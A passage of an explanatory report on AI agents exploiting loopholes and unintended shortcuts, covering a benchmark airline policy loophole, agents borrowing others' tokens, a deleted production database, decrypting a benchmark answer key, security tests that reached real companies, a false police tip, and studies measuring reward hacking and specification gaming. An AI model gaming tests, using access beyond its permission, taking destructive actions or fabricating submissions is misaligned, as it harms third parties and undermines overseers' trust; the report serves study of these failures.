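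Other airlines have different rules. American Airlines lets travel agencies buy a customer out of basic economy, but according to Travel Weekly's *American Airlines makes basic economy buyout easier for agents*, the dates, times and destinations must stay the same. That condition resembles the sentence in the simulated airline's policy. A company could reasonably adopt either arrangement, so it is hard to infer the purpose of a fictional airline's rule from what airlines generally do.

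Human employees sometimes suggest the route too. In a travellers' forum post, *Upgrading from Economy Basic to Economy Standard*, Randalman (2022) recounted that an Air Canada phone agent had advised upgrading a restricted ticket for about $50 per flight in each direction and then changing the dates. The traveller called this a "fortuitous loophole" and wondered whether the advice was accurate. It is a single anecdote, but it shows that an employee can offer the upgrade as ordinary help while the customer suspects it is a loophole. An employee may also know what the company tolerates, or can ask a supervisor. Opus 4.5 had only the written policy, though it could have used its transfer tool to pass doubtful cases to a human agent.

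The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, considered the behaviour aligned as long as nobody had told the model to follow the spirit of the rules. He expected that a human representative who noticed the option would do the same. When he put the case to several models, Opus 4.5's answer leaned towards helping the customer, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline. These answers were about a described case, and a model might act differently when it has the booking tools and is dealing with a distressed customer.

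Much of the disagreement comes from whom the agent works for. Bird's agent worked for the customer, but the agent in this test serves customers on the airline's behalf, so it owes some loyalty to the airline whose rule it is getting around. A passenger's own agent that found the upgrade route would only be doing what a well-informed traveller does. For the airline's agent, upgrading and then changing the flight is defensible, because the airline gets paid and at least one real competitor sells the same thing. Adding the downgrade is much harder to defend, because all it does is reverse the payment that made the first two steps look fair.

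### Rules on steps and rules on results

The airline's policy consists mostly of *rules on steps*, which permit or forbid a single action depending on the current state of the booking. A *rule on results* forbids an outcome, however the agent reaches it. The benchmark mixes the two, because the agent receives rules on steps, but the grading program checks the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer, regardless of the steps taken.

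In software, the difference can be as small as one word:

```
RULE ON STEPS
changeFlight(booking, new_flight):
    if booking.cabin is basic economy: refuse

RULE ON RESULTS
changeFlight(booking, new_flight):
    if booking.original_cabin is basic economy: refuse
```

The second version closes the upgrade route because the server stores what the passenger first bought, but the cancel-and-rebook route stays open because the new booking carries no record of the old one. To catch that, the server would have to compare each new booking with the passenger's recent cancellations and determine whether they are for the same trip.

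A rule on results also requires the airline to decide what it wants to prevent. It might want to stop basic economy passengers from changing flights at all, or only to stop them from doing so without paying for a better ticket. The table applies each aim to the routes in the test:

| Route | Rules on steps, as written | No flight changes for basic economy buyers | No flight changes at the basic economy price |
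|---|---|---|---|
| Change the flight directly | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Upgrade, then change | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Upgrade, change, downgrade with a refund | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Cancel within 24 hours and rebook in basic economy | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The last row shows the drawback of such rules. Either rule, applied strictly, would block passengers from cancelling within 24 hours and buying another cheap ticket, which the policy allows and Yao and colleagues present as good service. The airline would need to write an exception, and each exception could contain another loophole.

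Rules for a language model can be less exact than rules for a server, because the model can interpret a stated purpose. When Anthropic changed the policy's wording to explain that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct modification, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This is good evidence that the model could follow the rule's purpose once it was stated. The card doesn't report how many conversations Anthropic ran with the new wording, or whether the model then also refused the cancellations that the policy allows.

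### Faulty answer keys and the word "violation"

A failing score on this test is weak evidence that an agent broke a rule. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test, part of a university leaderboard for AI agents, reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and some tasks refer to dates that have already passed. Other tasks contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that followed the rules would fail.

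Princeton HAL also scores agents on only the 26 remaining tasks. The highest accuracy on its leaderboard is 58.8% with all 50 tasks and 83.1% with the 26. Its separate scores for policy compliance also rise, from 0.59–0.95 to 0.67–0.99. The faulty tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the increase, but the size of the change in accuracy suggests that many apparent failures came from faults in the test.

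*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conclusion from an audit carried out at Amazon. It found that errors in the tasks limited airline scores to roughly 70%, that 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked necessary detail, and that the faults had carried over into τ²-bench. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the uncorrected version, so their tie may reflect the test's limit more than any similarity between the models.

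The audit also shows that the benchmark rewards some workarounds. The airline accepts only one travel certificate, a kind of voucher, per reservation. In one task, the answer key has the agent cancel a shared reservation and book each passenger separately so that the customer can use several certificates. Cuadron and colleagues call this a "split-reservation trick". They corrected the passengers' names in the key but kept the trick. An agent therefore passes if it gets around the limit on certificates but fails if it gets around the limit on flight changes, and it can't easily tell from the written policy which limits are meant to be firm.

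A passing score doesn't prove compliance either. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can leave the database in the correct state without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. Someone has to compare the transcript with the policy to identify a violation. Anthropic's description of Opus 4.5 is better evidence than the score because it reports the steps the model took and quotes its reasoning. Those steps fit the term "policy loophole" better than "violation", since the model broke none of the written rules as it read them. Anthropic advised against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

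### Later versions and newer models

Anthropic sent its corrections to Sierra, which released a third version of the benchmark on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's authors. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement credits Amazon's audit and Anthropic's contributions for changes to the airline tasks. The project's documentation, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks, including removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. Neither description mentions the basic economy rule, so it is unclear whether Sierra closed the loophole in the policy, changed the answer key to accept it, or did neither.

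In at least one use of the second version, the correct response is still to refuse. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration of software that enforces policies on agents, includes a task in which a customer wants a new flight date for a difficult personal reason, and the listed correct outcome is to leave the basic economy booking unmodified. The grading method has not changed much either. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, used the corrected airline tasks and still graded its agents by whether the database exactly matched the expected one.

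Newer models are still tested on the airline tasks, but their published scores provide little information about loopholes. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, runs the test continuously to check the quality of the providers that host those models. On 29 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in OpenRouter's results with 79.9%. The remaining fifth could include upgrades that the answer key did not anticipate, ordinary mistakes and correct answers to faulty tasks, which the score does not separate. To find out whether 2026 models still use the upgrade route, someone would have to read their transcripts on the flight-change tasks, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5.

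## Other documented cases: borrowed credentials, a deleted database and tests that reached real systems

The airline's passengers were simulated, so the loopholes harmed no one. Agents have also used unintended shortcuts in real systems, some of which belonged to people with no part in the task. Most of what is known about these cases comes from AI companies' reports on their own models.

### Credentials the agent was not given

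Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Bird's case, for ordinary work before its release and reported behaviour that surprised or worried them. Some reports involved login tokens, which a server usually accepts from anyone who presents them.

One employee asked the model to open a *pull request*, a proposal to change a project's code, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model wasn't logged in. According to Anthropic's system card, it searched for a token instead of prompting the employee to log in. It found one that somebody had misplaced on an internal system and used it, though it had identified the token as someone else's.

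GitHub attributes a request sent with a colleague's token to that colleague, so an ownership check would not have helped here, although it could have stopped the gym cancellation.

Another task required the model to search the company's internal knowledge base, but it had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, the company's messaging service, on the computer it was running on, and used its user's account to ask a help bot a question in a public channel. This case is less clear-cut because the user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, though those permissions did not obviously extend to posting in the user's name.

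In a third case, the model set a variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED in order to use a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way. The warning was part of the variable's name, so the model could not have missed it. A threat of dismissal means little to a language model, but the prohibition still applied.

Other reports describe carelessness more than shortcuts. The model once shut down all of a user's processes on a system because one of them appeared to be broken. On another occasion, it destroyed changes a user had already made to some code.

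These reports led Anthropic to build a new test of the model's behaviour on a computer with a graphical interface. Researchers made each task impossible by the intended route and planted an obviously unwanted alternative, such as a hidden API endpoint or someone's login details. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the planted alternative. But it frequently improvised workarounds of its own, and did so more often than earlier models:

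- When the email it was supposed to forward did not exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent that.
- When it had to label an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created both the repository and the issue.
- When a web page was broken, it frequently ran code in the page or called an API that the developers had exposed by accident, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface.

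Of these cases, the broken web page is the most similar to the gym booking, and here the agent was also explicitly told not to take the route it took. The difference between planted and improvised shortcuts may exist because planted ones look like traps. Anthropic found signs that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, but did not test whether this explains the difference.

The staff reports are credible, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing stories about a product it is about to sell. But each report is only a few sentences long and has no transcript. An automated check of about a tenth of the model's actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found more incidents of the same kind, which the company calls "occasional".

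### The deleted database at PocketOS

Two months after the model's release, an agent using a borrowed token did much more damage. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, a commercial programming tool running on Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

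PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes before customers see them. When it came across a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

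Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions, so this one could also delete volumes. Crane did not know that, because Railway gave no warning when he created it. Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held live customer data and its own backups, and the most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old.

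The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the data from off-site backups.

Taking the token was an unintended shortcut, because Crane had meant it for only one purpose but Railway's software allowed the agent to use it for any. Deleting the live data, however, was a mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Even deleting a staging volume, as it apparently intended, would have gone beyond what anyone had asked it to do.

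If the guess had been right, the agent would have deleted some test data and continued, and Crane might never have noticed that it had used his token. Cases like this become public when they go badly wrong, so agents may borrow credentials without visible harm more often than published reports show.

The agent also quoted two rules it had been given. One forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. The other forbade guessing. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the first rule did not literally cover it. But the reason for that rule applied even more strongly to a database, as the agent itself said afterwards.

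The agent's statement, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain itself can write a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" for this reason. The deletion itself is much better supported. Crane quotes a public reply in which Railway's chief executive wrote that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", and Railway's later recovery of the data also fits Crane's account.

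Crane blamed Railway and Cursor more than the model. He had an interest in blaming them, since he was a customer with a serious loss and had already contacted lawyers. His description of the token still shows that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons were.

### The BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp tests how well an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Its answers are encrypted so that an agent can't come across them while browsing. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

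According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's account, the model began to suspect that its question came from a test. It went through a list of known tests and ruled one out after checking 122 of that test's questions. It then sent *sub-agents*, copies of the model with narrower assignments, to search for BrowseComp. The decryption method and password were in public code. The first copy of the encrypted file was in a format the model's web tool could not read, so the model found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

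This was reward hacking, but the model did not need anyone's account and did not break into a private system. There is no record of an instruction against looking for the answers, but their encryption is a fairly clear sign that test-takers are not supposed to read them.

Correcting for the unintended solutions lowered the published scores by only 0.24 percentage points. In a later version of the system card, Anthropic reports 11 such solutions in the set-up where several agents worked together. The company blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent set-up, an improved check found three more unintended solutions, which Anthropic marked as wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Only some of these cases involved the decryption, since the counts include answers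 that had leaked onto the web in other ways.

The reruns suggest that the model could have answered most of these questions without the leaked answers. Models may therefore take shortcuts even when they can do the task as intended, though this model could also have come across some of those answers by accident.

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records the case as a threat to the integrity of AI testing. It affected people who rely on benchmark scores to compare models. This is the mildest of the cases involving real systems, because nobody lost a booking or a database.

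### Security tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security test (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by searching the transcripts of its own security tests for anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were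 connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

The prompts did not name the systems the models were allowed to attack. The only limit was the statement about internet access, which was a false description, not a prohibition. A model that reached an outside system could conclude either that the description was wrong or that the system was part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later advised testers to write such limits as instructions, for example by telling the model it *should not* access the internet.

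Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations about the incidents on 27 July and published its findings three days later. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the incidents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This is not an exploit rate, because in many runs the model may have had no working connection, or may have found its fictional target and had no reason to look for another. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access in two of its security challenges. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, according to a running list of such cases by Willison (2026). That rate is far higher, though the institute counted any unsanctioned action, including unsuccessful ones.

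The count of six was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The original search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to security, found no further cases as serious.

### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

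Each of the three incidents in the July review involved a different model, and each model reacted differently to evidence that it had left the simulation.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs where it did this, it eventually recognised that the company was real but did not call off the attack. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data and, according to the September assessment, also deleted records.

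Claude Mythos 5 released harmful code on the public internet, where 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, it had correctly reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026. It also made extensive efforts to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

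The newest was an unreleased Anthropic research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it looked for alternatives among roughly 9,000 outside systems and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company had no connection to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. Tests for the September assessment supported this caution. Researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. The research model continued its attack in most of these reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

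In the reruns, the two older models also responded differently when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might be causing real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

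### An operational failure or an alignment failure

Anthropic at first considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information about their surroundings and then followed the exercise's instructions, without pursuing goals of their own. On this view, the main fault lay with the people who had left the connection open and had not watched the tests closely enough.

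By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation, and it now also attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. The other is *recklessness*, a willingness to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written about them.

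The evidence better supports the September view. If false information fully explained the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. The added clues made a large difference to Opus 4.7, but clearer evidence that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 also continued its original attack after recognising that the company was real.

There was also an operational failure, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test machines had been properly isolated. In both assessments Anthropic is judging its own product, and it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

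### Meta and Google

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the incident to Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's incidents, whose configuration error had given the model internet access. It also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the other company's internal environment.

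Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, so Meta's case is poor evidence that many testing companies make this mistake. It does suggest that the behaviour isn't peculiar to Claude, since a model from another developer did much the same when it had the opportunity.

Meta has published little else. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, the reporter Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Meta promised Fortune a full retrospective after its investigation. In its first statements, the company did not make clear whether the model noticed that its target was real.

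Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during another test that Irregular ran. According to reporting quoted by Willison, Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about these cases since July but confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal contacted it. Other developers may have similar unpublished cases.

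### What an order to attack does to the evidence

Bird never told his agent to break into anything. In the security tests, breaking in was the task, so the models only had to decide whether a particular target was permitted. When an agent is booking a gym class, the need to get past a security control is itself a warning that something is wrong, but in a security exercise it is a sign of progress.

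Other features of these tests make an attack on an outsider more likely. The models ran without the filters that normally block such activity in Anthropic's products. Security exercises often contain realistic companies and data, so realistic details do not prove that a target is real. Anthropic also points out that such tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even rare behaviour will eventually appear.

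Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the tests do differ from ordinary use. The 80% figure for Mythos 5, for instance, is not an estimate of how often an agent running errands would harm a stranger.

The tests are still relevant, however. The models had been through their usual safety training, and the recklessness that Anthropic describes also appeared when nobody had ordered an attack, as with the GitHub token. The models in the security tests misjudged whether a system was real or a safe copy, and agents face the same question in everyday programming. By its own account, the PocketOS agent deleted a live volume because it believed it was working in a test environment.

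On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, some from tests that included no instruction to attack. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, the model used the police department's online form to report that it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

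Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police department's system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the delay in reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip was a harmful fabrication but not an unintended shortcut, because the model used the form in the ordinary way and did not bypass any restriction.

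In other tests, agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a real government website. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), they sent one in May and 19 in August, and officials had processed none of them when the incidents were discovered. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the agents turned to the real site after practice versions failed to load. Anthropic did not name the site, but The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, identified it as the State Department's, citing two unnamed sources.

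In a clearer example of an unintended shortcut from the same disclosure, Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that its owners charged for. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that models worked around site restrictions in the company's internal use as well as in tests. Like the gym's booking limit, a paywall is a commercial rule, and an agent looking for information can run into one in almost any task. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

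The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Task given | Opening used | Limit the agent had been told of | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token (Opus 4.6) | Open a pull request | A token misplaced on an internal system | None reported, but it knew the token was someone else's | The token's owner | Anthropic's trial with its own staff |
| Slack token (Opus 4.6) | A task that required the internal knowledge base | A token on the computer it was using | None reported; it had broad permissions | The user whose account it posted from | Anthropic's trial with its own staff |
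| Broken web pages (Opus 4.6) | Tasks made impossible on purpose | Code run in the page, or an API exposed by accident | Use only the graphical interface | Nobody; the systems were test copies | A test designed to look for such behaviour |
| PocketOS (Cursor with Opus 4.6) | Routine work in a staging environment | A token created for managing web domains | No destructive git commands unless requested; no guessing | PocketOS, car rental firms and their customers | The founder's public post |
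| BrowseComp (Opus 4.6) | Find obscure facts on the web | A password in publicly available code | None reported, but the answers were encrypted | People relying on the test's scores | Anthropic's checks of its test results |
| Claude security tests | Break into a fictional target | An internet connection left open by mistake | A false statement that there was no internet access | Outside organisations, including a security company | Anthropic's review of its transcripts |
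| Meta security test | A security exercise | An internet connection left open by mistake | Not disclosed | An unnamed company | A news report, which Meta confirmed |
| Police tip (Haiku 4.5) | Invent and carry out tasks on random web pages | A public form | No logins, accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions | Philadelphia police | Anthropic's disclosure in October |

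## How often it happens: controlled tests and real use

A list of cases can show that agents take unintended shortcuts, but not how often, because people rarely publish accounts of runs that went as planned. Calculating a rate requires counting both the runs in which an agent took a shortcut and those in which it could have but did not.

### Shortcuts taken and shortcuts available

Suppose an agent takes half of the shortcuts available to it. Researchers who build a test around shortcuts put one in every task, so the agent takes one in 50 of every 100 runs. Ordinary errands are different, because a service that enforces its rules on the server may leave nothing to exploit. If only 1 task in 100 offers a shortcut, the same agent takes one in just 5 of every 1,000 tasks:

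```
share of all tasks in which the agent takes a shortcut
    = share of tasks that offer one × exploit rate

in the test:        1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50     (50%)
in ordinary use:    0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005    (0.5%)
```

Both figures describe the same behaviour, but the 50% is not the share of errands that go wrong, and the 0.5% is not evidence that the agent will behave well when a booking system is faulty.

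If each errand independently carries a 0.5% risk of a shortcut, the chance of at least one shortcut in 200 errands is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who gives an agent one errand every working day would reach 200 within a year.

Outside a test, it is hard to tell how many shortcuts an agent could have taken. If an agent books a class through the page for a date within the booking limit, there is no evidence of whether the server would have accepted a later one. A developer who reads the agent's transcripts can count the shortcuts it took, but usually not the ones it passed up. Researchers avoid this problem by building the tasks themselves, which is why nearly all published exploit rates come from tests.

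Researchers also differ in what they count, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Some count a shortcut only if it worked, some count any attempt, and one group counted agents that mentioned a leaked clue in their final reports.

### Rates when a shortcut is available

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. Three of the settings involve programming or a command line.

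| Setting | What counts as specification gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article when the file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Programming (an easy and a hard setting) | Writing code that passes a test known to be wrong |
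| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer because the grader will reward it |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, the measured rate is the difference between two conditions. If a model withholds the link from 30% of rude customers and 10% of friendly ones, its rate is 20%. The subtraction accounts for links the model leaves out by mistake. The researchers count a negative difference as zero, so if a model has no preference, chance can only raise its measured rate above zero.

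Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. Rates were highest in the easy programming, revealed-score and sales settings.

The instructions in the sales setting are ambiguous, like the airline's policy. They make the quota the model's top priority and tell it to "avoid" discounts above 10%, so a model that records a sale at a 21% discount may have understood the limit as a preference that the quota could override. When the researchers explicitly prohibited the invalid sales, the rate fell to nearly zero, so some of the original rate probably reflects loose wording. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguities may remain elsewhere, but point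 out that at least one model had a low rate in most settings, so the intended behaviour was usually clear enough to follow.

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, published in the same month, is closer to the work of an agent. Each model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. Each task has six steps and involves cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program or reconstructing damaged records. Every task can be solved honestly. Thaman copied the way public tests are often set up, with grading files in places the agent can read, rather than planting shortcuts. The prompt doesn't mention monitoring or cheating.

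The exploit rates of the 13 models, on the standard tasks and on harder versions of them, were:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
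| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

A rate of 0% does not mean that the model never cheats. If an agent takes no shortcuts in *n* runs, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for its true rate is:

```
upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)
```

Thaman gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the shortcut rate for the two Claude models, which corresponds to about 275 observations. After only ten runs without a shortcut, the limit would be 31%.

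The smallest differences in the table mean little, as Thaman cautions. The paper also gives separate rates for each kind of job, some as low as 0.3%. These figures look more precise than the stated number of runs allows. Each model worked on ten instances of each job, so even if all six steps count separately, the lowest possible rate above zero is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be affected by this.

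Opus 4.5's rate of zero also depends on the kind of task. The model could complete Thaman's tasks honestly, but in the airline conversations, where it looked for ways around the ban on flight changes, the correct response was to refuse the customer's request. Aikido's gym agent, which got around the booking limit in nine of ten conversations, also had no permitted way to book the class its user wanted. A low rate on tasks that an agent can complete honestly is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when the rules forbid what the user wants.

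### What raises and lowers the rate

Both studies found higher rates in models that had gone through more *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170% (a 100% increase would take a model from 10% to 20%, for example). The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained this way. The next smallest was 56%. Averaged across the models, the increase was larger in the programming and command-line settings (301%) than in the others (43%).

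Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. The rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, about 23 times as high. Reinforcement learning can't explain the whole difference, because everything after the initial training differed between the two models. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, V3 and a related model, R1, differed by only 56%. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size, which seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on the rest of the training. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to a high rate. The Claude 4.5 models had the lowest rates in Thaman's table, and their training included some reinforcement learning as part of a broader programme of training for safety and helpfulness.

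More reasoning before acting raised the rate slightly. Six models gamed the specification more often with a large reasoning budget than with a small one, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The effect varied between settings. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with reasoning switched off.

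Aikido's researchers expected that their gym agent would have refused more often with reasoning switched on. The results for the older Claude models partly support this. A little reasoning was no worse than none and may have been better, but the models then got slightly worse as the reasoning budget grew.

The difficulty of completing a task honestly had a more consistent effect. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks, in which successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12 and the available shortcuts stayed the same. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13. Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each task depended on the one before. Cheating rates rose sharply in chains of five, the shortest that included a step whose result the agent could not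 check for itself. A test made up of short, easy tasks would therefore probably underestimate how often an agent takes shortcuts on long ones.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two changes to the instructions. The first gave the model an alternative to completing an impossible task, such as permission to skip it. In the data entry setting, this brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate dropped to 7%. It helped much less in the programming settings. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, rates fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed the same or rose slightly for the others.

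The second change named the specific exploit and told the model not to use it. This lowered the average rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but again made only a small difference in programming. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because users rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid. Bird, for example, learned of the cancellation fault from his agent, so he could not have told it beforehand not to use the fault.

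Thaman changed the environment instead, by restricting access to files and checking each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. An exploit rate therefore depends on the model, the task and the environment, and changing any of them can change the rate several-fold.

### Looking for an answer that may not be there

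In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a shortcut that they had created by accident. Their game was meant to test scientific reasoning. An agent designs drones, sends out small batches, tries to work out why some do not come back, and then submits a final design and a report. Some reports seemed to contain more than the agents could have learned from these trials. The researchers discovered that their API had been returning each scenario's internal name, which could reveal what the agent was supposed to work out. One name included "env_shift", from which an agent correctly guessed that conditions would change between the practice round and the final one.

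The leak affected 13 of the models. Their final reports repeated the hidden name in 20% (Grok 4.20) to 62% (GLM-5.1) of trials. These figures only roughly indicate how often agents exploited the leak. The API included the name in its reply to an ordinary request for the list of permitted actions, so an agent could read it without looking for anything improper. An agent could also mention the name without having relied on it, or rely on it without mentioning it.

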